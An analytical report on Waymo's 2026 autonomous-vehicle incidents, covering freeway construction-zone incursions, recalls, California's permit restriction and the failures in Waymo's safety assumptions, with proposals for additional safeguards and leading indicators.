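Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, Sataua reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of how its cars drove into roadworks the next spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

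Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its June update improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight and slowed the cars when they might be in one. The company also improved its remote assistance and its tracking of planned closures. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Sataua dates the return to late July, perhaps referring to passenger rides.

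The remedy did not prevent further incidents. Drawing on the later recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

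According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. The department found that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions. Before lifting the restriction, it wants evidence that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

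Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. It told reporters that nobody had been hurt, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with officials to resume the rides. The absence of injuries is a fair point, but it is hard to call the incidents isolated when there were eleven in less than six weeks, after a recall for the same kind of behaviour.

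On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each apparently covers its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. According to Rivers, the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo fixed this with software before filing the recall. Waymo has no final remedy for the closed lanes, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

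### Which assumptions gave way

These documents do not list the assumptions in Waymo's safety case, so the middle column of this table is inference. The last column is based on the documents and press reports.

| Event | Assumption in question | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Changing the prediction software leaves other features safe | Waymo's field monitoring, a media report and police citations |
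| School bus, January 2026 | A remote assistant will correct the car's mistakes and not add new ones | Video and the school district's reports |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Slowing down is a sufficient response to floodwater | An empty car drove into the water |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | The cars recognise closure signs or already know about planned closures | Not stated; a Waymo committee reviewed the events |
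| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | The software ranks hazards correctly near roadworks | Not stated; the same committee reviewed them |
| Freeways, October and November 2026 | The June remedy also works at other roadworks | Not stated for most; a widely shared video showed the police incident |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | The cars recognise when a person's instructions replace the usual rules | Not stated |

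A guard that only brakes for solid objects would probably have done little about the buses or the closed lanes, because a car can break either rule while the road ahead is clear. For planned roadworks, a conventional guard could compare the car's position with a list of closures. This guard would need no learned perception, but somebody would have to keep the list accurate, and the list wouldn't include a police officer who has just stepped into the road.

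The 13 freeway entries in April and May happened on three days, so several cars probably entered the same roadworks, and the first could have warned the others. As another safeguard, the operator could close a lane to its whole fleet as soon as one car detects that it is behind the cones, and reopen it after a person has checked. A useful leading indicator would be the number of closures the cars encounter that are missing from the operator's maps.

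The best time to find the school bus fault was before the August release. Waymo could have replayed recorded encounters with school buses through the old and new software and looked for cases in which only the new version moved off. Its recall report doesn't describe the tests before release, so the company may have done something like this. If it did, the next safety case should explain why those tests missed the behaviour.

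Regulators face a different difficulty, because crash reports come too late to serve as a leading indicator. In January 2026 a mandatory crash report led NHTSA to investigate a Waymo that had struck and injured a child near a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The school-bus investigation began without such a report, since there had been no crash. California's new rules allow police to cite a company when its car commits a moving violation, which gives officials a record of dangerous driving that doesn't depend on a collision or on the operator noticing. The rules also let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area electronically, so a fire crew can keep them away without relying on each car to recognise the scene.
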